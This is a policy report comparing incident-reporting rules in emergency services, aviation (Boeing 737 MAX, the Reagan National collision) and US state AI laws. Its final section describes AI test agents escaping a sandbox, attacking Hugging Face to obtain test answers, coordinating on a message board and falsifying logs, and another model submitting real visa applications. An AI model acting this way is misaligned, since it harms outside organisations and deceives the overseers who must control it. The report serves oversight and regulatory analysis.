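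The harm caused by the missing messages is hard to separate from the harm caused by other mistakes. Saunders concluded that a better response might have saved one or possibly two of the 22 people who died, and would have brought faster treatment to the injured. Some of the failures he identified, such as the unused stretchers, could have happened even with perfect communication. The police also failed to lead the response as their own plans required, so even a complete message might have reached a service that nobody was coordinating.

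### The inquiry's recommendations

Saunders's recommendations covered joint training and exercises, communication between the services' control rooms, and how long injured people wait for paramedics. He chose to monitor some of the recommendations himself, and in June 2023 he held hearings on what the organisations had done about them. The National Police Chiefs' Council coordinates and tracks the work of national police bodies, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendation hearings*. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service accepted the criticism. In its *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Russel called the service's response that night "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

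Hearings can establish whether a service has rewritten its procedures or trained its staff, but not whether messages will get through in the next attack. Attacks on this scale are too rare for the before-and-after comparison that hospitals could make with thousands of patients. The nearest substitute is a realistic exercise, and under Cabinet Office guidance, responders should practise the information-sharing parts of their plans. Manchester's services held such an exercise, Winchester Accord, a year before the bombing. It showed that the force duty officer could become overloaded, but the police had not fixed the problem by the night of the attack.

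## Aviation: compulsory reports, protected reports and a withheld test result

Emergency services rehearse for attacks because real ones are too rare to learn from. Fatal airline crashes are also rare, but aviation produces many near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close to each other. Regulators in Europe and the United States collect accounts of these events through two channels. Staff must report serious events, and they can report anything else that worries them, with some protection from punishment.

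### A report in the European Union

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers any event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so if nobody corrects the problem, so it includes near misses. Staff must report an event if it may pose a significant risk and belongs to a listed category, such as near collisions, structural defects or fuel problems. A separate regulation contains the detailed list, according to *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

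The duty to report falls first on individuals, including captains, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and ground-handling staff. Suppose a captain has to climb suddenly to avoid a light aircraft. Her report then goes through these steps.

| Step | Who acts | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the airline | The captain | 72 hours from becoming aware of the event |
| Report to the national authority, or to EASA if it certified the airline | The airline | 72 hours from becoming aware of the event |
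| First results of the analysis and any planned action, if the airline finds a safety risk | The airline | 30 days from the captain's report |
| Final results | The airline | Three months, in principle |
| Copy to the European Central Repository, a shared database | The national authority | 30 days from entering the report in its own database |

The two 72-hour limits can run one after the other, so the authority may not hear about the event for six days. A six-day wait would be too long in an emergency, but these reports are meant to prevent future accidents. A different EU law requires people to tell investigators about accidents and serious incidents without delay.

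Once the authority has the report, it must review the airline's rating of the risk and monitor what the airline does about it. If the airline's action is inadequate, the authority must make sure the airline does more. The fire department in West, Texas, had no comparable duty to act on the chemical inventories it held.

If the captain had noticed only a confusing procedure that was not on the list, she could have chosen whether to report it. If she did, and her report pointed to a possible safety risk, the airline would have had to pass it on. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for the airline in this case and requires only that it report "in a timely manner".

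Regulators and accident investigators can search the shared database directly. Other interested parties must ask for what they need and explain why. A national contact point decides whether each request is justified and normally gives details only about the applicant's own equipment or operations.

The captain's name does not go into the national database. Her employer may not penalise her for what she reported, and nobody may use the report against her in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The state may not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that it learned of only through the report. She loses these protections if she broke the rules wilfully, or if she showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law still applies, although a member state may extend the protections to criminal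 cases.

### A report in the United States

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, traces the US reporting programme to a lack of information sharing revealed by the investigation of a 1974 crash. In December of that year, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

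The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA made this change to guarantee anonymity and so increase the flow of information. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), as the NASA-run programme is called, is open to anyone in aviation, and the FAA still pays for it.

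A pilot's report from April 2024 shows what the system collects. The crew was following the river to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when the aircraft's collision-warning system alerted them to a helicopter about 300 feet below. They never saw the helicopter, and the controller had not mentioned it. The pilot suggested better separation between arriving aircraft and helicopters on the river. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduces the report. The NTSB investigates transport accidents and is independent of the FAA.

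NASA first checks whether each new report describes a crime or an accident, and if so, passes it on with the names included. If a report is urgent, NASA removes the names and promptly sends it to the FAA and others who need it. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. The analysts combine reports of the same event, delete anything else that could identify people, and put the result in a public database. Anyone could read the April 2024 report there, including the FAA and the operators of the helicopters.

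The system protects a pilot in two ways. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, the pilot can show the stamped strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

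- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have noticed it.

A report to NASA does not replace a compulsory one. US controllers must report any suspected loss of the required distance between aircraft as soon as practical, and no later than the end of their shift. Controllers and many airline pilots also have their own protected reporting programmes, in which a committee with members from management, the union and the regulator reviews each report.

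An American pilot can report to NASA without having to trust her employer or the FAA, whereas the EU system relies on people inside the airline to keep a reporter's identity confidential. The drawback of NASA's independence is that it can warn the FAA about a hazard but cannot order anyone to remove it. Other industries have taken an interest in the model. NASA (2021) discussed applying it to other fields, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems for harmful events involving AI.

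### Boeing's simulator tests

Both systems depend mostly on events that people notice at work. A manufacturer can learn about a danger much earlier from tests that outsiders never see, just as an AI developer can from evaluations. Boeing had such a test result for the 737 MAX six years before the aircraft's first fatal crash.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

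Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. The software countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from one sensor at a time.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined the aircraft's development for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. It found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, a certification term for a failure expected to kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

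The test showed what would happen if a pilot reacted slowly, and an airliner has to be safe with slow pilots too. A single slow response does not show how most pilots would react, and Boeing's internal documents gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time. Boeing repeated the test finding in its documents for several years, but the committee found no evidence that the company had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

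Four of the Boeing employees who knew about the result were authorised representatives, whom the FAA relies on to check a manufacturer's work on its behalf. None of them reported it to the FAA. Because authorised representatives work for both the holder of the information and its recipient, the FAA can appear to have been told when nobody outside the company knows.

### How MCAS changed during design

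Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The pilot in the 2012 simulator test faced this version. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could act without a high g-force and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected the first movement.

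In June 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, published a timeline of what the agency knew about the change. Boeing did not submit certification documents describing it. FAA flight-test staff knew about the new version, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. In a second report, in February 2021, the inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

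Telling some people at the FAA was therefore not enough, because the agency had no reliable way to pass the information to those who needed it. Japan's science ministry and NISA had similar trouble with the American radiation maps in 2011. A document submitted for certification would have been more likely to reach the engineers who had to review the system.

In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing's simulator tests had activated MCAS without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause it to activate. The test pilots therefore did not face the other alarms that the fault would set off, as the crews of both aircraft did. Even if Boeing had sent the FAA every test result, the results would have made the problem look easier to diagnose than it was.

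### Which rules applied

Boeing had to show the FAA that the aircraft met the agency's safety standards, and it could rely on accepted assumptions about pilots. No rule clearly required it to submit a simulator result that cast doubt on those assumptions. The FAA's main rule on reporting defects, section 21.3 of its regulations, covers failures in products that a company has already manufactured. The 24-hour reporting deadline begins only once the company has determined that a reportable failure occurred.

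Boeing and FAA officials told the House committee that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed, since a compliant model had crashed twice in less than five months.

Federal law did punish deception. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how widely MCAS could operate. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. The charge concerned the pilots' dealings with the training group, so it did not settle whether Boeing should have disclosed the 2012 test. A law against lying was not enough to get the test result to the FAA, because the FAA did not know there was a result to ask for.

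Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. An applicant for approval of a large airliner must now give the FAA specified safety-critical information, including:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the flight path without a command from the pilots
- any failure that the applicant expects, or has concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic
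- any new information or design change that would materially alter what it has already submitted.

The duty applies even where the FAA has delegated certification work to the manufacturer. Each knowing violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

Under this law, Boeing would have had to disclose the 2016 redesign. It is less clear that Boeing would have had to disclose the 2012 test result. A company could argue that one slow response did not mean it had concluded that the failure was catastrophic, especially if its formal analysis assumed a faster response. A rule requiring disclosure of all test results for such systems would remove that argument, but it would also give the FAA much more material to read.

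### Close encounters near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet was landing on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac that passed beneath the approach. The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would stay clear of it.

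Several organisations already held records of helicopters and airliners coming close together near the airport. The NTSB collected the following counts after the collision.

| Record | Period | Encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | The FAA and its data-sharing programme |
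| Radar, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | The same | 85 of those above | The same |
| Radar, within 500 feet of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 | The FAA |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | Airlines and the data-sharing programme |
| Airline pilots' protected reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and the data-sharing programme |
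| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | The FAA and its data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' protected reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | The FAA and its data-sharing programme |
| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | The public |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | The Army |

The data-sharing programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools information from airlines, manufacturers and government. Its analysts produced the first two counts in the days and weeks after the collision. KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reported the counts that March, when the NTSB urged the FAA to act.

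The 15,214 encounters equal 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights over the period, but many were probably routine. Radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other. The 85 closest encounters, which occurred about twice a month, are harder to dismiss as routine. In every one, the airliner was arriving.

There were fewer written reports, but in them pilots and controllers explained what was going wrong. They described helicopters flying above their permitted height, missing traffic warnings, confusion around runway 33, and one controller handling helicopters and airliners at the same time. The investigation found that most of these problems were also present on the night of the collision.

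### Why nobody acted

The FAA's monitoring compared airports across all their traffic, and Reagan National looked ordinary. Aircraft near the airport received 13.9 automatic instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The analysis did not separate helicopters from other traffic, so it could not show the specific danger over the river.

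A second FAA system scanned radar data for risky encounters and sent the worst to human reviewers. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA classified none of them as a near midair collision, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. This check could miss dangerous encounters because a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without breaking the rules if its pilot had agreed to keep the jet in sight.

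Other organisations had only some of the relevant data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the radar counts. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data and did not routinely use what the FAA published. It also had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data. An analysis after the collision found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had gone above the altitude limit at least once.

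Pilots who caused an alarm often never learned of it, because the warning sounds in the airliner and not in a helicopter without the same equipment. Homendy reported that one civilian operator changed its procedures when it found out that its helicopters had been triggering alarms. It is difficult to identify later which aircraft caused an alarm. Analysts studied 366 instructions to climb or descend issued near the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123.

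The FAA's rules required airlines that identified a hazard to tell anyone who could help reduce it. But the agency had no established process for telling helicopter operators that they had been involved in a close encounter, and operators could not ask about encounters they did not know about.

After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group repeated the recommendation in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why managers had not adopted it. The group also asked for warnings on pilots' charts at places where conflicts were likely. The FAA refused because its term for such places, "hotspots", applied only to aircraft on the ground.

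In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the position of the route and the FAA's failures to review routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations. Better analysis would have strengthened the controllers' case, but they had identified the problem without it. They lacked a manager with a duty to answer them. The FAA removed the part of Route 4 near the airport immediately after the collision, so a remedy had been available beforehand.

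The NTSB made 50 recommendations. In one, it asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them. In another, it asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in an encounter while the data still exist. Homendy told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide material that investigators requested, or had sent incomplete answers, even after agreeing to cooperate.

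### The case for and against protecting reporters

A pilot who has accidentally broken a rule has a good reason to keep quiet unless the law protects the report. Suppose the penalty is a 60-day suspension and the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out by other means. A pilot who stays silent then faces an average suspension of three days, while one who files an unprotected report faces 60. If the FAA cannot use the report, the average is three days either way. If the FAA also waives the penalty for pilots who report, they face no suspension, while silent pilots still face an average of three days. The ASRS rules provide both protections to pilots who meet the conditions.

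Protection also helps when managers discourage reporting. A former quality-control specialist at the Reagan National tower told the NTSB that staff often didn't file compulsory reports because managers said the reports made the facility "look bad". She said she had faced retaliation for raising concerns, and spoke to investigators only after retiring. The duty to report did not prevent this, since the local managers who should have enforced it had an interest in fewer reports. A channel that bypasses those managers gives staff another way to raise the problem. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using their protected programme.

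The main objection is that people who break safety rules escape punishment. According to AOPA, pilots often file a report to qualify for the waiver, so some may care more about their licence than about safety. The FAA still receives the information, however, and the conditions exclude deliberate violations and pilots with a recent record of violations. Penalties are also less likely to prevent an honest mistake than a deliberate violation. Some deterrence against carelessness may still be lost, and neither system's rules fully prevent this.

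Confidentiality can also keep information from people who would use it well. ASIAS gave the NTSB only summaries of the pilots' and controllers' protected reports. Under a 2012 agreement, the programme's board must approve the NTSB's requests for information and anything the NTSB publishes from it. Members might share less without this control. The nuclear operators made the same argument about INPO's analyses. But the control protects companies as well as the individuals who wrote the reports, and the case for protecting companies is weaker. Removing names is enough to protect a pilot, and the number of close encounters at an airport doesn't identify anyone.

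Protection does not guarantee that people will report. Eisenbraun's law journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* asked whether immunity was the system's "vital provision". The Army's experience suggests that reporting also depends on other things. Investigators found little fear of punishment in the helicopter unit, whose crews said they were comfortable raising concerns. The Army's near-miss system accepted anonymous reports, although it did not offer immunity. Yet the brigade's pilots had filed no reports of near collisions around the airport.

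The pilots did not explain why. Homendy cited research in which pilots gave three common reasons for not reporting: the effort involved, fear of consequences, and doubt that anything would change. Immunity addresses only the fear of consequences. Shorter forms would help with the effort, and telling pilots what happened to their reports would help with the doubt. Radar data can also show when people are not reporting, because a unit whose helicopters often pass close to airliners should have near-miss reports on file.

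## The Hugging Face breach and the thresholds in US state AI laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California had required AI developers to report critical safety incidents since 1 January, but state officials said the breach fell below the law's threshold. OpenAI made the breach public, although California law did not require it to.

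### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models escaped, reached the internet and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the test answers there.

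| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI notices irregular activity by its agents |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 10 August | A California official tells a legislative hearing that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold |
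| Late August | Outside investigators publish their findings |
| 16 November | California's attorney general sues OpenAI |

The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, so it knew about the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. Hugging Face's disclosure described an automated attacker, which OpenAI identified five days later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also notified the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

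OpenAI then gave access to two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI controlled the investigators' access, so it could also limit what they examined. The investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thought the investigators had done a good job but said it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when, which is probably the first thing a safety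 regulator would have asked.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used his power to demand answers from OpenAI when he subpoenaed the company in October. He sued it in November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an account of the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

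If both figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. But the figures come from one side of a lawsuit that no court has ruled on, and they do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

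### The definition of a critical safety incident

The reporting duty is in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses, and an event that meets any one of them is reportable. Two of the clauses use the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

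- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table compares each clause with the breach. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds.

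| Clause | What makes an event reportable | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack by agents that had evaded control, but no reported harm on the scale required |
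| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". This is hard to dispute for the clauses on weights, catastrophe and loss of control, because each requires a kind of harm that nobody has reported.

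The deception clause requires no harm, and the breach arguably met it because the agents had falsified their logs. The statute excludes evaluations only in this clause, and only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the wording does not support KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could still argue that breaking into one company did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does not explain how to judge this, and the developer has to make the first judgement about its own conduct.

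The harm requirements were partly a concession to the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that amendments had limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The breach would have met the clause on loss of control if that clause had not required an injury. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still objected that the law made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025).

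State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would also have set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The NRC's worksheet for nuclear plants also covers anything the staff do not understand and which other bodies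 they have told. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify the company its agents attacked.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for these reports, which members of the public can also use. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year.

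Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to *large* frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the law for failing to do so.

Even for a large developer, the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The chance of escaping detection weakens the deterrent further. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If the state detected one unreported incident in ten, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who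 chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The details in the table come from National Law Review.

| Part of the duty | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same computing threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
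| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident, under the four clauses above | A critical safety incident; a malfunction or wrong answer does not automatically qualify |
| Content | Date, reasons for reporting, short description, and whether internal use was involved | An incident report, which the developer can amend as it learns more |
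| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it did; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Protection for the reporter | Exemption from public records requests | No private lawsuits for violations of the Act, though other legal claims remain possible |
| Follow-up by the recipient | Cal OES must review developers' reports | The office implements the Act, and the attorney general enforces it |

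New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI backed the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements than California's.

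A shorter deadline would not have changed much in this case, because OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July. If the breach had been reportable, and if OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due by 4 August in California and by 23 July under New York's rule. New York's wording matters more when a developer investigates slowly. In California, a developer could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its investigation is complete, but New York's deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

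### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI made seven recommendations after the breach.

| Recommendation | Related problem in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The harm requirements in SB 53 |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The agents escaped during a test |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine |
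| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | A week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's finding |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The agents had faked parts of their logs |
| Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | Developers may fear that reports will lead to lawsuits |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share lessons across the industry | No California rule required OpenAI to tell its competitors what went wrong |

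The recommendation on near misses needs a careful definition of the term. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that cause real-world harm as incidents. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, so the breach was a near miss only in relation to the deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses in SB 53. A law that added near misses without also recognising smaller harms could leave out the event that prompted the change.

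Bonta's lawsuit shows why developers might want a safe harbour. His complaint cites the number of incidents that OpenAI gave his office, so other developers now have a reason to count theirs narrowly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier policy paper, proposed protecting companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. A narrower version could follow the US aviation rules, which protect pilots' reports unless they are about accidents. With a similar exception for attacks on other companies, the state could still have used OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach against it, but not reports of escapes that harmed nobody.

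Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure on 3 August. On 21 August, OpenAI itself called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the July breach and some failed attempts.

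The definition would leave out agents that escape a test but stay inside the developer's own network, and agents that misuse a public website without defeating its security. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example of the second kind. Anthropic, another frontier developer, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the incident to the government voluntarily.

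Some critics think OpenAI's proposal would protect it from competition. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra staff and monitoring could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI had argued in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot afford such costs. It has since said its own new safeguards caused great cost and delay.

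This objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring than against reporting, since a report takes little work once the developer knows what happened. But a reporting deadline that runs from discovery could give developers a reason not to monitor their agents, so the two requirements are hard to separate. Lawmakers could limit the burden by keeping the computing threshold, which few small companies reach. Kimura himself accepted that the protections might be needed even if they also helped OpenAI.

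### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws on 18 September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted advice on extending compulsory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that Newsom presented it on 18 November.

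The report recommends wider incident reporting and shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom the legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025.

Other recommendations address weaknesses of the METR and Redwood investigation. Licensed independent organisations would have adequate access to test models throughout development and would give regulators their unredacted findings. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning these evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

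The state could also order a developer to shut down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Cal OES would have to investigate after each such order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. In July, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so this rule might not have led to a shutdown order or an investigation. GovAI's proposal would instead tie investigations to the seriousness of the incident.

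None of this is binding without legislation. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

Federal policy was also moving towards disclosure. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

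### Too many reports or too few

A lower threshold would produce more reports, and the recipient would need staff to read them. Suppose ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, close to the number OpenAI gave the attorney general. Cal OES would receive 800 reports a year, more than the NRC's estimated yearly total of event worksheets. If each report took an analyst a full day, four people could handle them. The total could be much higher if developers reported every minor rule violation by an agent, or reported doubtful cases to avoid penalties.

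Mission Local reported that SB 53, under its present threshold, also failed to cover unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems by Anthropic's and Meta's models, and an incident in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The hijacking happened two months before the Hugging Face breach but became public only after it. If OpenAI had discovered the hijacking at the time and a law had required a report within 15 days, the state could have asked about OpenAI's test environments before July. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would then have changed them, and Babcock & Wilcox did not act on the comparable warning its engineers had from Davis-Besse.

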